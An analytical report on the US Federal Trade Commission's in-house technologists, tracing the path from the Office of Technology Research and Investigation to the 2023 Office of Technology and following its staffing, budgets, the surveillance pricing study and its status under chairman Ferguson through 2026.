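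Radia's reasons also differed from McSweeny's. He said the aim was not necessarily to bring more cases or to win them. One of his examples was the FTC's action against Apple over purchases children made on their parents' devices. The dispute was over whether Apple acted reasonably in letting people make more purchases for fifteen minutes without re-entering a password. A technologist might conclude that the window was a sensible compromise between security and convenience, and persuade the lawyers not to pursue a claim. Radia also wanted technologists to help the FTC's economists measure how much harm consumers had suffered, evidence that Ohlhausen had found lacking in the big data report.

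Embedding would have brought technologists to competition cases without a new bureau. But each would have worked for a lawyer or an economist, possibly as the only technologist present, and without a director of their own who could take their disagreements to the commissioners.

### Soltani's testimony

Soltani, who helped create OTRI and was chief technologist at its start, gives the best-informed account of what was wrong with the office's position. In *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani* (Soltani, 2021), he told the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2021 that the problem went beyond the choice of bureau. "Due to political pressures", which he did not explain, the FTC had put the technologists in an obscure business unit among the consumer protection bureau's IT staff, in the same group that maintained the computers lawyers used to search through evidence. He said this arrangement, which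 was still in place when he testified, limited the technologists' ability to report to decision-makers and dramatically reduced their influence on important investigations.

McSweeny had assumed that OTRI was benefiting consumer protection to the detriment of competition. If Soltani is right, consumer protection wasn't getting the full benefit either. As a technologist, Soltani had an interest in arguing for technologists, but he was describing a specific arrangement that the FTC could easily have disputed.

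Soltani strongly supported a proposal before Congress to create and fund a new bureau. He wanted to call it the Bureau of Technology and Data Protection, because a bureau with only "privacy" in its name might not take on problems like biased algorithms. Modeled on the Bureau of Economics, it would do its own research and lend its experts to other bureaus for particular cases. His bureau differed somewhat from McSweeny's, because he described it as a hub for the agency's "many consumer protection missions", and the divisions he named as its users all belonged to the Bureau of Consumer Protection. His most useful example for competition is in a footnote citing a report that French officials won a major antitrust case against Google by relying on technologists, rather than lawyers, to build it.

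He also warned that a new bureau could add another barrier between teams at the FTC. The agency's bureaus already worked in isolation too often, he said, and even within consumer protection, three divisions often looked into the same companies without working together. He advised the senators to focus on the results they wanted before the details of the organisation chart.

One obstacle he described came from the FTC's ethics rules rather than its structure. As the FTC read them, technologists who had worked on a matter could never work on it again after leaving, even for a state attorney general, so many stayed off active cases. According to Soltani, the FTC did not apply this restriction to its lawyers or economists. A Bureau of Technology would have been a poor use of money if its staff kept recusing themselves.

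### The Office of Technology

The FTC launched its Office of Technology on 17 February 2023, under the chair Lina Khan. The commission approved it by four votes to none (FTC, 2023). Those in favor included Slaughter and Christine Wilson, the only remaining Republican commissioner, who was about to leave (The Washington Times, 2023). The unanimous vote is a sign that the idea was not especially partisan, though it did not bind any future Republican majority.

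Stephanie Nguyen headed the office as chief technologist. She had been in the post since October 2022, and before that had been a research scientist at MIT and had worked in the White House's US Digital Service, according to Edwards (2023), in *FTC Creates Office of Technology*. The FTC gave the office three jobs, covering both consumer protection and competition:

- to support investigations, by helping to choose investigative techniques, going through the data and documents that companies hand over, and designing remedies
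- to advise on policy and research, including studies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order companies to answer questions even when it has no case against them
- to follow new technologies and market trends, and to keep in touch with outside researchers.

In the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, Nguyen explained that the technologists would form a central team under her, with specialists in areas such as security, software engineering and machine learning, and that the office would send them wherever the agency needed them. Casework came first, and might include testing whether a company's claims about an AI product were true. They were already working with lawyers and data scientists on the sale of people's location data. They also helped with the terms of settlements. The FTC had begun requiring some companies to use login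 checks that resist phishing, or to publish a schedule for deleting data and keep to it. A lawyer can write "reasonable security" into an order without technical knowledge, but needs help from someone who has it to specify a login check that a phishing site can't defeat.

OTRI's work moved into the new office. Nguyen credited OTRI's staff, the Technology Enforcement Division and the privacy lawyers with showing that technical expertise strengthens cases. She also wrote that her team would keep working with technologists in the bureaus. The result was therefore partly the central team McSweeny wanted and partly the embedded technologists Radia had recommended.

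The FTC did roughly what McSweeny had asked for in the more modest version of her proposal. The chief technologist now had an office independent of the consumer protection bureau. It is harder to say whether the office was "fully staffed", because the FTC promised "dedicated staff and resources" without giving a figure. The office's remit included competition, which was McSweeny's main point, but nearly all the examples Nguyen gave at the launch were about consumer protection. Nguyen mentioned competition in connection with changes in digital advertising, but said nothing about mergers or pricing algorithms.

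The FTC created an office rather than a bureau, so the technologists had no director equal in rank to the heads of the three existing bureaus, and lawyers still ran the cases. The office gave the FTC no new legal powers, but a bureau would not have done so either, and technologists could influence cases without running them, as economists have for decades. The office also made a practical difference, because a competition lawyer with a question about software no longer had to borrow someone from another bureau's IT unit.

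Neither Khan nor Nguyen mentioned McSweeny when they announced the office, so although it resembles her proposal, their announcements don't show that the proposal led to it. They presented the office as the next step in the agency's history and as a way to catch up with enforcers elsewhere. Nguyen's list of those enforcers was longer and more definite than McSweeny's, and covered Britain, France, Japan and five other countries. The White House OSTP (2023), the president's science and technology office, called the launch "a huge step forward" and tied it to the Biden administration's wider work on competition.

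Nguyen called the launch a significant commitment to "sustaining a structure for technologists". But the commission had made that commitment itself, and Congress had not written it into law. A later majority could vote to close the office, and a later chair could shrink it by not replacing people who left.

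## Staff, money and technical capacity since McSweeny left

The Office of Technology outlasted the leadership that created it, and the FTC still listed it in 2026. It is harder to tell how many technologists work there and what difference they make. The FTC publishes detailed staffing and budget figures for the whole agency but almost none for its technologists.

### What to count

The simplest measure of technical capacity is the number of technologists, but that doesn't show whether any of them can read pricing software or whether ethics rules keep them off active cases, a problem Soltani complained about. Money is easier to track, but a bigger budget may not add technical capacity, since the FTC could spend it all on lawyers and rent.

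Access to evidence depends on the legal power to demand a company's records and on computers that can handle them, but neither helps much unless someone knows which records to request. McSweeny cared most about how technical expertise affects cases, which is also the hardest effect to see because investigations are confidential. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a precise settlement term came from a technologist or a well-read lawyer.

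### How many technologists

In July 2018, Simons put the number of technologists in OTRI at about eight. The whole agency had between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time equivalents (FTE, which counts two half-time employees as one) through the 2010s, according to Gould (2026), in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*. OTRI's technologists were therefore about 0.7% of the staff. This share excludes any technologists in the other bureaus.

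The FTC asked Congress for more staff for the new office, citing the fast development of AI, in a budget request quoted by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The FTC also planned to expand its technological capacity in its fiscal 2025 request, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The request doesn't show how many people the FTC hired, and the agency's later accounts of the office describe its mix of skills without giving a total. Even 24 technologists, three times Simons's figure, would have been only 2% of the agency's staff in 2023, so its overall staffing would barely change if it tripled its technologists or lost them all.

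### The budget rose, then fell

The whole-agency figures come from the FTC's own table. Fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 2025 began in October 2024.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 310.0 | 1,101 |
| 2020 | 331.0 | 1,128 |
| 2021 | 351.0 | 1,123 |
| 2022 | 376.5 | 1,119 |
| 2023 | 430.0 | 1,217 |
| 2024 | 425.7 | 1,292 |
| 2025 | 425.7 | 1,225 |
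| 2026 | 383.6 | not yet reported |

Gould, the FTC's acting inspector general, explained why staffing rose and then fell. The funding increase of almost 40% up to 2023 let the agency hire about 175 people. Congress then cut the budget by 1%, and the agency got no extra money to cover a 5.2% pay rise for federal employees. Expecting further cuts, the FTC offered staff incentives to leave. About 250 people left in fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number.

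The table understates that loss because FTE counts the months people worked before they left. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who had become chairman in January 2025, told House appropriators that May that the agency had started the fiscal year with roughly 1,315 people (Ferguson, 2025). Subtracting 250 departures gives about 1,065, not counting anyone hired during the year. Ferguson expected staffing to reach its lowest level in ten years.

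Rehiring has been slow. The FTC hired three attorneys between January and September 2025, and by February 2026 it was hiring 15 more, along with ten paralegals and seven statisticians. Statisticians could help with a pricing algorithm, but Gould mentioned no plans to hire software engineers or security specialists.

She did not discuss the Office of Technology. The technology staff whose departures she listed worked for the chief information officer, who runs the FTC's own networks. Bennet (2026), in *Mark Gray Resigns as FTC CIO*, reported that this officer left too, in July 2026. These losses could affect how safely the FTC stores evidence, but they don't show how many people it has available to interpret that evidence.

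The 2026 appropriation is still 24% larger than the 2019 one before adjusting for inflation, which accounts for much of the difference. Congress also required the FTC to spend at least $10 million of it on a new responsibility under the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent. The FTC planned to spend $6 million of its first $10 million on computer systems and the rest on 19 staff. So its technology spending can rise without improving its ability to investigate pricing software.

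The FTC under Ferguson told Congress in May 2025, in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, that its on-site data capacity was "insufficient to meet the needs of current law enforcement investigations". Its data was growing by 15% a year, and it wanted $3.2 million for cloud storage and computing. The admission is more believable because the agency was asking for $42.1 million less overall, though agencies tend to describe their needs as urgent when they ask for money. The FTC later won a $14.6 million grant from a federal technology fund to build a data analysis system.

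### What the technologists produced

The longest list of results is the FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point*, which covers June 2021 to January 2025. The outgoing leadership wrote it about its own record, and it includes no failures. It also starts 20 months before the Office of Technology existed and includes cases such as the one against Meta, which the FTC had begun under Simons.

Some entries do look like the work of people who understand software. The FTC ordered five companies, including Ring and the maker of a WeightWatchers app, to delete models or algorithms trained on data they had improperly obtained or kept. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition after alleging that the system had wrongly flagged innocent people as shoplifters. In the Twitter case, staff drafted a requirement for login checks that would keep the company from reusing security data for other purposes.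 For most of the cases, though, the leadership did not separate the technologists' contribution from the lawyers'.

Public writing is easier to credit to the office. In one post, staff explained that hashing an email address, a technique OTRI had described in its tracking study, does not make the address anonymous. They also published guidance on preventing common security flaws and lists of questions for outside researchers to study, including some on algorithmic pricing.

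Competition got more attention than it had at the office's launch. The FTC held a technology forum with 21 foreign competition agencies. It also joined the Justice Department in a legal brief telling a court that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. The issue is close to McSweeny's concern about rivals using the same pricing software, although writing such a brief doesn't necessarily require anyone to inspect the software.

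The leadership also reported that it had "clarified" its ethics guidance for technologists considering a job at the FTC. This relates to Soltani's complaint, but it doesn't mean that the FTC lifted any restriction.

### The surveillance pricing study

The study that best tests McSweeny's argument began in July 2024, when the commission voted unanimously to order eight companies, under section 6(b), to explain their pricing tools. The companies are intermediaries that sell software or advice to the businesses that set the prices. The FTC used the term "surveillance pricing" for targeting prices with personal data, such as a shopper's location or browsing history.

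The orders required each company to explain what it sold, how its tools worked, where the data came from and how the tools affected prices and sales. The companies also had to list their clients and hand over contracts with the biggest ones. In January 2025, staff published their first findings in research summaries (FTC, 2025), based on documents from six of the eight companies: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey.

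The six had at least 250 clients between them, ranging from grocery chains to online casinos. Some of their tools recommended prices and could update them from once a month to once a minute. Others sorted shoppers into groups for promotions or changed the order of products in search results. The data could include a shopper's mouse movements, how much of a video they watched and what they left in their cart. Retailers often supplied their own customer records.

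Several companies said their tools increased revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin gains of 1–4%. Those figures come from the companies' documents and marketing, and companies selling pricing tools have an incentive to overstate their effects. A higher margin can also come from lower costs. Staff did not establish that any shopper had paid more. Some of the companies objected that their tools weren't designed or used to set individual prices.

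Staff explained the tools mostly by describing what a business could do with them. In one example, a retailer shows a new parent more expensive baby thermometers first. In another, an office supplies retailer bases each store's prices on a nearby competitor's, then shows website visitors the prices at the store closest to them. This closely resembles the Staples pricing McSweeny had talked about in 2016. Nine years later, the FTC could explain how such a system would work, but it presented the example as hypothetical and named no retailer that used one.

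The commission voted 3–2 to let staff publish, according to the FTC, with Republicans Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) supported the study but objected to publishing "early impressions" after a few months of document collection, with hypothetical examples in place of factual findings. He accused the Democratic majority of rushing to issue a press release before Trump took office three days later. He also warned that companies might cooperate less if they feared the FTC would release damaging material before they had given their side.

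Ferguson was right about the evidence. The study was meant to find out what these tools do to prices, and staff wrote that this part was still under way. Their duty to protect trade secrets explains why they didn't link findings to particular companies, but not why they relied so heavily on invented examples. Ferguson's warning about cooperation is weaker, because companies have to answer a 6(b) order, although they can answer slowly and grudgingly.

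Even unfinished, the study revealed more than the outside tests of Staples.com and Google's job ads, because the FTC had client lists, contracts and internal documents. But the FTC did not report inspecting or running any of the software, so the study still depended on how the companies described their tools.

As chairman, Ferguson has been able to finish the surveillance pricing study. In July 2026 the FTC's page on it still described the study as under way, though the page may just have been out of date.

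### The office under Ferguson

In February 2025 Jake Denton replaced Nguyen as head of the office, with the title of chief technology officer. He had been a technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation and had graduated from university in 2021, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Most of the early chief technologists, by contrast, had been academics with technical backgrounds.

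The FTC's organisation chart for 5 December 2025 lists Ian Mason as the office's acting head, and the agency's leadership page still did in May 2026. On its page about the office, the FTC describes experts in security, data science, AI and other fields, but it also writes that the office "will facilitate the onboarding of technologists". That wording seems to date from the office's launch in 2023, so the page is poor evidence of who works there now.

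On 15 April 2026, the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee that four components carried out the agency's work: the three bureaus and the Office of Policy Planning. It did not list the Office of Technology. Twelve days earlier, the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* had named that office among those that support the bureaus, so the omission doesn't mean it had closed. But it does suggest that the FTC's leaders no longer treated technologists as central, since they could have listed the office alongside Policy Planning.

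The same budget request has no separate line for the Office of Technology, though it assigns 71 FTE to privacy and identity protection and 224 to enforcement on mergers and joint ventures. The technologists are probably among the 294 FTE classed as support, which would also include administrative staff. The request therefore doesn't show whether the office has grown or shrunk since 2023.

### Whether a smaller FTC can do the work

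Ferguson's main argument for a smaller agency was that it had hired "radically" more people than its budget could support, and he wanted staffing at "a place we can actually afford", as PYMNTS reported from a Bloomberg story. Gould's account of the pay rise and the flat budget supports this argument.

He can also point to the $354 million the FTC returned to consumers and the Treasury in a year, and to its $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon, which included $1.5 billion in refunds. But large cases take years, and the FTC brought the Amazon case, over Prime subscriptions, in June 2023, while the agency was still expanding. The settlement therefore isn't a fair test of what the smaller staff can do.

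By 2026 Ferguson wanted the FTC to grow. He had requested 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2026, and for 2027 he asked for 1,183 and $426.7 million, about $43 million more than the agency had. He told MLex (2026) that he needed the money for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, but he did not name technologists among the hires.

The case against leaving them out is mostly about independence. At the office's launch, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania said in-house experts would let the FTC use its own knowledge "rather than relying on the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing" (quoted in Verger, *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*). He was speculating about a new office, but the surveillance pricing study is a good example of the problem, because the only figures staff had on the tools' effects came from the companies selling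 them.

Cost is another argument for in-house technologists, and it ought to appeal to Ferguson. The FTC has struggled for years to predict what it will spend on outside expert witnesses. To control that spending, it has turned to its own experts, and the Bureau of Competition used them in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, according to Gould. She didn't say how many of these experts were technologists, and many may have been economists. But if in-house experts save money in court, in-house technologists may well do so too.

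The White House now has more control over whether the office stays open. Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court held that a president may do so, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *alvaro bedoya* page. The FTC had told Gould beforehand that such a ruling would not affect its daily operations. That may be true of the staff, but a president who can remove commissioners who disagree can much more easily get the vote needed to close the office.

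Under the same ruling, a later president could rebuild the office just as quickly. Attorneys at the law firm Wiley say in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes the FTC's enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. That is a problem for technical work, because a 6(b) study or a case about software can easily outlast one chair's tenure.

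In April 2026 the commission had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador. In November Trump nominated a third, Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*).
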